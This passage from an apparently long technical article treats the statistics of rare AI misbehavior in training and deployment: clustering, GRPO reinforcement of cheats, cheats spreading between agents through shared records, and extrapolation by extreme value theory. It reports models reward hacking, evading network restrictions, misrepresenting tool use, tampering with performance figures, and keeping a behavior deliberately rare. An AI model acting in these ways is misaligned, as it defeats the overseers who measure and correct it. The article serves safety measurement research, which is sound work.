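The rates of 3 in 141,006 and 4 in 481 million differ by a factor of more than 2,500, but Claude did not become that much safer between July and September. Most of the added transcripts came from settings where this kind of incident was less likely or impossible. Many may not be complete episodes, since a subagent's log can be a separate transcript. A rate of 4 in 141,006 would also be wrong, because the fourth incident came from outside the original 141,006 transcripts.

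News coverage can make the larger denominator look like the natural one. Anthropic already knew about all four cases when it began its scan, but *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) says that finding them required scanning roughly 481 million transcripts.

Neither denominator gives the risk in an environment with an open connection. "Could have obtained internet access" describes all 141,006 runs, but the number with a working connection and a target that the model could not reach inside the exercise may have been far smaller. If it was 1,000, the six runs imply a rate of 0.6%. The overall rate is the product of two numbers:

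p = (share of runs with the dangerous opportunity) × (rate of misbehavior in those runs).

The overall rate of misbehavior depends on how often the model has an opportunity to misbehave, which better isolation reduces, and how often it takes that opportunity, which better training reduces. An overall rate of 1 in 23,500 could therefore come from a reckless model that rarely had the opportunity or a careful model that often did.

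About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes included reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused because its environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in certain computer-use tasks, where the rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic estimated such rates from weighted samples of each family of tasks. The overall rate helps to estimate how many times these acts occurred in the run, while the computer-use rates are more useful for predicting what the model will do on its next such task.

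## When misbehavior clusters, spreads or is rewarded

Mythos 5 most often excused harmful acts as simulated in certain computer-use tasks, where its misbehavior rate was many times the average for its training run. Most of the formulas so far assume that rollouts are independent and share one constant rate, and uneven rates like this break that assumption. Training can break it too, because misbehavior that earns reward becomes more common, and agents that see one another's work may copy it.

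### One bad environment in a thousand

Suppose a run draws its tasks equally from 1,000 environments and the average misbehavior rate is one in a million. The rate could be the same in every environment, or all the misbehavior could occur in a single environment, where it would affect one rollout in a thousand. A laboratory tests the model on a million rollouts, 10,000 in each of 100 environments chosen at random.

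| Where the misbehavior occurs | Environments tested | Rollouts in each | Expected events | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly in all 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| In one environment | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 90% |
| In one environment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |

In the middle row, the test has a 90% chance of leaving out the bad environment and so finding nothing. The other 10% of the time, it finds about ten events. Spreading the same million rollouts over all 1,000 environments removes this problem.

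Survey statisticians measure the effect of clustering with the *design effect*, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of a count:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of rollouts per environment. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the verdicts are within an environment. It is 0 if the environment makes no difference and 1 if every rollout in an environment gets the same verdict. It equals the variance of the environments' true rates divided by p(1 − p).

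In this example, ρ is only about 0.001, which sounds negligible. But with 10,000 rollouts per environment, D is about 11, so the million rollouts are worth about 91,000 independent ones. With 16 rollouts per environment, D would be 1.015. (The formula assumes an unlimited supply of environments. Because the test covers a tenth of them, the exact factor is 10.)

Variance beyond what the binomial or Poisson formula predicts is called *overdispersion*. A common way to model it is the *beta-binomial* distribution, which gives each environment its own rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. The beta distribution appeared earlier as a prior for one unknown rate, but here it describes how the true rates differ between environments. The number of events in *m* rollouts from one environment then has

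mean = mp, variance = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

The beta-binomial is convenient, but its two parameters can't describe every kind of clustering. With the same mean and ρ as the bad-environment example, it predicts that the test will find nothing about 79% of the time. The true figure is 90%; the prediction is too low because the beta distribution spreads some of the risk over other environments.

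Clustering is most damaging to conclusions from tests that find no misbehavior. Suppose the model misbehaves every time in the bad environment, so that the average rate is 1 in 1,000. The test finds no misbehavior 90% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is more than 300 times too low. It is sounder to bound the number of bad environments, which could be as high as 28 at the 95% confidence level if 100 of 1,000 are tested and no misbehavior is found.

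A test must produce some events to give any information about ρ, but a few can be enough. In Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, all five successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 occurred in the same scenario, out of 14 tested. If the attacks were independent and the scenarios equally risky, the chance of all five occurring in the same scenario would be 1 in 14⁴, or about 1 in 38,000. The five successes are therefore closer to one independent discovery than to five.

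When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B only background information, it tampered with recorded performance figures in every run designed to test for that, but never with training data, configuration files or code in the runs designed to test for those. Its overall score of 21.7% is not close to its rate in any of these categories, although each contained only four prompts.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in high-scoring attempts from three families of research tasks. METR then examined every attempt in those families and found many more cases, because many cheats had failed and so had not scored highly. This search could have missed a family in which every cheat failed, so the clustering may partly reflect where METR looked.

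### How one lucky cheat gets reinforced

Clustering by task would occur even if the model never changed. Training adds a feedback loop, and the arithmetic of GRPO shows why it can be strong for rare acts. If *k* of the *G* attempts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantage of each rewarded attempt is

A = √((G − k)/k).

In a group of 16 with one rewarded attempt, that attempt's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, 15 honest attempts fail, and the sixteenth passes by cheating. All of the group's positive signal then goes to the cheating attempt. If eight honest attempts had also passed, its advantage would be only 0.88. Cheating therefore gets more than four times as much weight on a task the model can't do honestly, which is also where cheating increases its expected reward the most.

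One such group rarely changes a model much, because each update averages over many groups and the learning rate limits the update's size. The effect builds through repetition. As a cheat becomes more probable, it appears in more groups, which gives the algorithm more chances to reinforce it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this growth with an equation borrowed from population genetics. Let L = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of a behavior, and let *g* be its selective advantage, meaning how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within the group. In its simplest form, a replicator equation for this is

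dL/dt = κη·g,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If *g* stays the same, the odds grow by a fixed factor in each period. Suppose they grow tenfold every 100 steps, starting from one in a million, and each step has 512 rollouts, as in the training of R1-Zero:

| Steps | Rate at the start | Rate at the end | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
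| 101–200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 201–300 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 301–400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 |

A perfect review of all 51,200 rollouts in the first 100 steps would find no misbehavior 82% of the time. Nine tenths of the events come in the last 100 steps.

The smooth curve is also misleading because the algorithm can't directly reinforce an act that no rollout contains. A cruder model captures this better. Suppose an act occurs once in a million rollouts until it first succeeds, after which reinforcement raises the rate to 1 in 1,000 for the rest of the run. Over a million rollouts, 37% of runs have no events, and the others average about 580. The average over all runs is about 370, whereas multiplying the starting rate by the number of rollouts would give 1.

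Counts like these are bursty, with long quiet stretches and then many events close together. The first event matters far more than its share of the total, because every later event depends on it. If a laboratory notices the first cheat, withholds its reward and fixes the task, it prevents hundreds of others, but by the two-hundredth the model has already learned the habit. In practice, an increase would take more than one rewarded cheat, so a laboratory would usually have a few chances to intervene.

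Chance events early in training may also cause runs with the same setup to diverge. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times using GRPO with groups of 16. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, and the model graded its own answers from 0 to 9. The results ranged from a model that claimed human-like feelings to one that said its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and an outside grader would probably have kept the runs closer together. Still, one run would not have been enough to predict the range of the other 59.

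### When the rate falls, rises or stays low

Whether training makes an act more common depends on what the training rewards. In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues followed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 60 training steps, with instructions that told the model to leak sensitive information over the network while it solved coding problems. Risky rollouts became rarer with a reward for correct code and more common when the team added a reward for following instructions.

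The code reward reduced leaks, though it didn't target them, because the model tended to write harmful code instead of a solution, which earned a poor score. A more capable model might write both, and the reward would then no longer reduce leaks. The experiment covers one model and one scenario, so it shows that the direction can change with the reward, but not how often that would happen in a frontier run.

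An act can also spread without earning anything itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. For reinforcement learning, its central term is

change in the average trait ∝ Cov(s, A),

where *s* scores the trait in each attempt and *A* is the attempt's advantage. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. Two of the successes switched off a log, and so did one of the 12 failures. The average of *s* times *A* is (2 × 1.73 − 0.58)/16, or +0.18, so the update makes switching off the log more common even if it helped nobody succeed. In a simulation with a fixed list of actions, the paper kept the reward function the same and varied only how the trait correlated with the quality of the action. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones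 less so.

These equations partly predict what happens in real training. The Beam team fitted the learning constant to a single run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would improve in 318 post-training runs. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. The team also found that changes in the reward function accurately predicted how far training suppressed misbehavior. This is encouraging for behavior common enough to measure before training, but an act that has never appeared has no measured starting rate to put into the equations.

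Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations including OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in a trait's rate into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

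A trick that works in one environment gets reinforced only there, while a general habit of looking for whatever the grader rewards gets reinforced everywhere. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough task diversity can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at first. The boundary between runs where it becomes dominant and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line when rarity and diversity are both on logarithmic scales. This suggests that each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of this reasoning multiplies the diversity needed by a fixed factor. If this holds for real models, adding environments to a run makes tricks specific to one environment less important but may strengthen a habit that applies to all of them.

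A learned habit can also create new clusters of misbehavior. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained a model with its own payoff displayed, such as a balance or score. The model learned to chase the displayed number in new domains at the expense of the real task. Its misbehavior would therefore cluster in episodes that display a payoff, and a test without such displays could miss it.

But training does not always amplify misbehavior. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about how it was being graded or overseen as a stretch of reinforcement learning went on, while the rate of observed, successful reward hacking across all the training environments "remained very low". This rate excludes failed attempts and undetected cheating. But if few cheats earned a reward, the algorithm had little cheating to reinforce, which is consistent with the equations above. The rate of rewarded cheating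 in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was also roughly stable.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reward hacking was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning. The team built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and Qwen models learned to reward hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In separate experiments with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples instead of rewards, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models extended reward hacking to new problems much more readily.

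Evidence on reward-seeking in general is also mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader and some other authority wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A growth rate measured in one model's training may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

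### When agents copy one another

Rollouts can influence one another even when the weights stay fixed, if agents share files, messages or a record of past work. Suppose that each event leads to *R* copies on average, and each copy to *R* more. For *R* below 1, one original event produces

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

events in total. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the run's count is 1/(1 − R)² times its mean.

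If a run has one expected original event and *R* = 0.9, the expected total is 10 events, but 37% of such runs have none and the standard deviation is about 32. With 10 expected independent events, the standard deviation would be 3.2 and almost no runs would have zero events. If *R* is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating passes between agents. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, mostly running one OpenAI model. In each programming problem, one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test and allowed them to stop and report the fault.

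In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

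A laboratory that catches a cheat but leaves it visible to other agents may therefore still see a cluster of cheats. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this. Warnings from honest agents reduced copying, especially when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

Agents can also misbehave together without copying each other. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that statement, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it. One line in a shared prompt can therefore make misbehavior more likely in every rollout that uses the prompt.

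Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. An agent's chance of cheating was 44% if at least one of its neighbors had cheated and 2% otherwise.

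Not all of this was imitation. Eleven percent of the 191 other agents is about 21, but only six agents in a network had the planted cheater as a neighbor, so most of the first cheats were probably not copies. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The task also mattered, since none of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

The network results also provide less independent evidence than the number of agents implies. They account for 9,167 of the 20,111 agents, but this counts 2,292 agents from 12 networks once in each of four rounds. If the intraclass correlation within a network were 0.1, the design effect in a single round would be 20, and the 2,292 agents would provide about as much information as 115 independent ones. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence of copying, because Vaid changed only what was in the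 record.

Results from one model may not apply to another. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every agent had fixed weights, so the experiments can't show whether copied cheats become a lasting habit. In a training run, accepted copies could also be rewarded, and copying and reinforcement would then strengthen each other.

Less controlled cases suggest that a cheat can spread quickly. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library while working on mathematical proofs. After one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker, the false proofs were stored in the library as accepted work, where other agents found them. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Counting the 34 false proofs as independent failures would greatly overstate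 the evidence, since they all relied on the same flaw in the checker.

Copying is harder to separate from a shared cause after the fact. In the OpenAI incident, agents used a message board to exchange ways around their restrictions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read the messages may therefore have been unusually likely to misbehave anyway, which would make the messages look more influential than they were. Isolating the agents would have prevented most of the misbehavior if the messages caused it, but if the task had already pushed the agents toward cheating, they would have kept looking for exploits on their own.

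## Extrapolating from a small test to a billion rollouts

The simplest way to forecast how much misbehavior a long run will contain is linear scaling, which multiplies a measured rate by the number of planned episodes. Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of its training episodes. At that rate, a hypothetical run of a billion episodes would contain about 100,000 such events.

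If the 0.01% came from 30 events in 300,000 transcripts, the exact 95% interval for the billion episodes runs from 67,000 to 143,000. But that interval covers only sampling error. The forecast also assumes that the test and the run share the same tasks, model and monitor, and that the rate stays constant throughout the run. Modest failures of these assumptions can move the answer outside the interval:

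| Assumption | A way it could fail | Events in a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | Half as many episodes offer a useful network shortcut | 50,000 |
| Same model | The new model takes such shortcuts three times as often | 300,000 |
| Same monitor | The monitor in the test caught only half of the cases | 200,000 |
| Constant rate | The rate doubles after every 100 million episodes | 10.2 million |

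Linear scaling is also of little use for behavior that never appeared in the test. If a million rollouts contain no events, linear scaling gives an estimate of zero events in a billion, while the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3,000 expected events.

### How well linear scaling predicted real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how well this kind of forecast works for chat models. The company took recent conversations between users and an older model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write its own. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, such as lying about the use of tools. OpenAI used the share of replies with each behavior as its forecast and compared it with the rate in real conversations after release.

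*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI says errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Over a billion replies, those rates give 17,000 and 352,000 cases. The same grader produced both figures, so comparing them doesn't test whether the grader was right.

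A forecast should also be more accurate than assuming the new model will behave like the old one. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviors, and its average score was no better. It did better on the behaviors a developer most needs to know about, those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own release, which kept the model and the mix of conversations the same. Most of the largest errors remained, so these came from differences between the test system and the live one. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A laboratory forecasting a training run has an advantage because it can test a checkpoint in the same sandboxes it uses for training.

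The constant-rate assumption did not hold well even for a released model. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may be due to OpenAI updating the instructions it gives its models.

Errors are larger when the tasks change more. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors connected to agentic work, such as misreporting what the model had completed, than for the other behaviors. The old conversations are mostly short chats, so they contain few situations where these six behaviors could occur.

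OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the behavior would still occur 5,000 times in a billion rollouts.

The limit is higher for behavior nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. On that assumption, finding nothing new ruled out only behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000, or 29,000 events in a billion.

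### Learning from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. If a laboratory scores how close the model came to failing on each task, the highest scores provide information about failures that the test was too small to produce. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, is designed for this kind of extrapolation. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records.

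Let S(x) be the share of tasks that score above *x*. For *n* independent tasks, the chance that none scores above *x* is

P(max ≤ x) = (1 − S(x))ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·S(x)).

This is the earlier formula for no events in *n* rollouts, with a score above *x* as the event. Now suppose that the upper tail falls off exponentially, so that S(x) = e^(−(x − μ)/β) for large *x*. Substituting gives

P(max ≤ x) ≈ exp(−e^(−(x − μ − β ln n)/β)).

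This is the Gumbel distribution. The number of tasks, *n*, appears only in the term β ln *n*, so every tenfold increase in *n* raises the typical maximum by about 2.3β. A test of 1,000 tasks that measures β well can therefore predict the typical maximum for a million.

If the suitably rescaled maximum score converges to a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution is one of three types. The Gumbel type covers tails that fall off roughly exponentially or faster, including the tail of a bell curve. The Fréchet type covers heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common. The Weibull type covers scores with a hard upper limit.

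A related method, *peaks over threshold*, uses every score above a high threshold *u* instead of only the maximum. Under broad conditions, the amount *y* by which scores exceed the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive and ends at a finite limit if ξ is negative. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential tail that leads to the Gumbel distribution.

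### From ten high scores to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the Gumbel case to language models. They start with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 even if its first hundred answers are all harmless.

For *n* queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define three measures. The *worst-query risk* is the largest of these probabilities. The *behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen cutoff. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, which equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Two hypothetical sets of 10,000 queries show how far apart the measures can be:

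| Measure | Every query at 1 in 10,000 | One query at 90%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 90% |
| Behavior frequency, with a cutoff of 50% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

In the first set, no single query looks dangerous, but the model will probably fail on at least one of them.

The method forecasts Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, and uses it as the prediction for the worst of *n* queries. It first turns each probability into a score,

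ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and can take any value, so a straight line through the scores never predicts a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, they estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher, and fit a straight line to its logarithm:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q_ψ(n) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, so

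−log n = a·Q_ψ(n) + b, and therefore Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints this last formula with log n − b in the parentheses, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has log n + b instead. Converting the score back into a probability gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 tasks, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. These are rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000). Their scores are −2.91 and −2.22, and the line through the two points has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. For 10,000 tasks, log n is 9.21, so the forecast score is −1.53, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. With the misprinted sign, the forecast probability would be 99.9%.

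| Tasks | Probability that one task in this many exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.87 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in tasks halves the exponent, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. In general, the fitted line makes −log Q(n) fall as a power of n. The model in this example would probably pass the test with no failures, yet the forecast is that a run with 100,000 tasks will include one that the model fails a tenth of the time.

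The forecast is sensitive to the few scores it is based on. If the highest probability in the test had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 tasks would fall from 10% to about 1%. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 also cover only one factor of ten in rarity, from 1 task in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A forecast for a billion tasks extends the line through those scores by six more factors of ten.

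### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, which assumes that −log p is log-normal.

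For worst-query risk, the straight line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The log-normal baseline's were off by 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. With tests of 1,000 queries, the straight line's error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten. For aggregate risk, which is closest to the chance of at least one event in a run, the errors were 1.3 powers of ten for the straight line and 2.5 for the baseline.

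The gap was widest for behavior frequency, where the average errors were about 0.8 and 3.7 powers of ten. A bell curve that fits the ordinary queries well can fit the extreme ones badly, and a small error in the tail causes a large error in the estimate of how often queries cross a cutoff.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because this takes only a single pass to compute, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted that it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

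The largest extrapolation in these experiments spanned three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, since a billion queries is only a little further along a logarithmic axis. But a longer extrapolation is more likely to involve kinds of query that the test never included.

Schwarzer and Niekum found evidence of such failures. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, defining the risk as the chance that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, by factors of 5 to 246. These figures exaggerate the typical error somewhat, because they come from the deployment size at which each forecast did worst, and the fits used only 44 prompts. Still, eleven errors in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. On several other measures of the same kind of data,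 such as the length of the reply, the forecasts tended to be too high. Those scores appear to level off near an upper limit while the fitted line keeps rising.

They trace the errors to three causes. The ten highest scores vary by chance, the true tail may curve where the method assumes a straight line, and the test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of task. They demonstrate the third cause with an agent that learns to cross a grid to a goal. About 0.15% of the grid layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, in which case the line describes only the safe layouts. A set of 1,920 layouts contains about three. They also prove that two mixes of tasks can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

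Even small changes to a task can matter. In an experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a separate model reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The paper also accurately forecasts the worst case from the observed distribution of probabilities, using the formula 1 − P(risk ≤ τ)ⁿ. But that was a much easier test, because the second set of requests was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would have put rewordings of the same requests in both.

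### When the queries are training tasks

To apply the method to reinforcement learning, a laboratory would replace queries with training tasks. The elicitation probability becomes the chance that one rollout on a task contains misbehavior. The number of tasks is then different from the number of rollouts, because the model attempts each task several times. R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs came from 332,800 draws of a question, with 16 outputs each. A forecast for the worst task should use at most 332,800 as *n*, while the aggregate risk has to count all 16 attempts:

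1 − (1 − p₁)¹⁶(1 − p₂)¹⁶…(1 − pₙ)¹⁶.

Measuring the probabilities is also much harder. A rollout with hundreds of tool calls can go wrong in many ways, so no fixed sentence can represent misbehavior, and the laboratory has to sample each task repeatedly. If a task has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, seeing about ten failures takes 100,000 rollouts, and 1,000 such tasks take 100 million. A probability of 10⁻⁸, like the one in the worked example, would be impractical to measure without methods such as importance sampling, which make failures more frequent in the sample and then correct the estimate to account for this.

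The most serious difference is that the model keeps learning during the run. Linear scaling and the fitted line both describe a single checkpoint. If reinforcement makes a behavior more common, a forecast from an early checkpoint can miss nearly all of the events.

Training changes the shape of the tail as well as its level. In the grid experiment, ordinary training for higher reward reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 15, although that was not its purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum also trained the agent specifically to make the forecast accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, their training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

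A model could learn to score well on such a measure without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password after the part of its reply that the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a version of the game with stricter instructions. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained one never did.

In these experiments, training happened to make the worst cases milder. Training that rewards cheating would make them more severe, especially on tasks the model can't do honestly. The ten highest-scoring tasks at one checkpoint may therefore not be the most dangerous later. A laboratory would have to repeat the fit at several checkpoints and add up the expected counts for each stage, and it would still be guessing about later stages.

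A model might also keep a behavior rare on purpose, and no extrapolation from rates would reveal this. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* found that current models can take an action at a very low chosen rate when instructed to.

### Extrapolating severity

Threshold methods can also forecast how bad the worst events will be, with severity as the score. The expected number of events more severe than *s* in *N* rollouts is

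N · P(S > u) · (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The first two factors give the number of events above the threshold *u* by linear scaling. The third is the share of those events that also exceed *s*.

Suppose that a test of a million rollouts contains 200 events that cost more than $1,000 to repair, and that the fitted scale σ is also $1,000. A billion rollouts would contain about 200,000 such events. The number that cost more than $1 million depends almost entirely on the shape of the tail:

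| Shape (ξ) | Expected events above $1 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 200 |

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√k for *k* events above the threshold. If the 200 events give an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.71. With σ held fixed, the forecast could then range from less than 0.001 events to about 19. If ξ is 1 or more, the average cost of an event above the threshold is infinite, so a forecast of total cost is meaningless.

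Zhou tried to use ξ to compare the toxicity of four small language models' answers, and found three ways to get a false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The toxicity scores also ran from 0 to 1 and clustered near 1, which made the tails look heavy until Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale. Finally, one pair of models appeared to differ at one of five thresholds, but not at nearby ones.

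Detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes at least 1,570 events above the threshold from each model. That is feasible when the threshold marks the top 5% of answers. If only one rollout in a million exceeds it, each model would need about 1.6 billion rollouts.

Lowering the threshold provides more events, but the generalized Pareto formula may not describe the tail accurately from that lower point. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that ξ and σ belong to one policy and one threshold, so a system that keeps learning has to choose the threshold repeatedly. A fit from an early checkpoint would be as unreliable for estimating severity later in training as it is for estimating frequency.

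These methods also require a severity scale on which differences between values are meaningful, because the formula uses the amount *y* by which an event exceeds the threshold. Severity can be measured in dollars, or in the number of words or tokens a model produces when it fails to stop. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses reply length as a measure of wasted computing power and estimates the probability that a reply exceeds a given length. The paper uses artificial prompts and warns that its results are not estimates of how often this happens in real use.

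Most reviewers of misbehavior use ordinal grades instead, such as 1 to 10. A 10 is worse than a 9, but nobody has established that the step from 9 to 10 equals the step from 2 to 3. Renumbering the grades in the same order would change ξ without changing any judgment. Only four grades lie above a threshold of 6, so there is hardly any tail to fit. The scale also stops at 10, so no fit to such grades can forecast anything worse than a 10. A laboratory can still scale up the count at each grade linearly if the test contained enough events at that grade.

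## Sampling methods that bring rare failures within reach

*Rare-event simulation* makes failures happen more often, then corrects the estimated rate to account for the increase. Unlike extrapolation, it lets researchers observe failures that an ordinary test would be too small to produce. Direct sampling, which counts failures in ordinary rollouts, needs about 100 million rollouts to measure a one-in-a-million rate with a relative error of 10%. Under ideal conditions, rare-event simulation can reach the same precision with a few hundred.

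### Drawing from a model that fails more often

In *importance sampling*, a laboratory draws rollouts from a second model, called the proposal, which fails more often than the model under study. It gives each rollout *x* the weight

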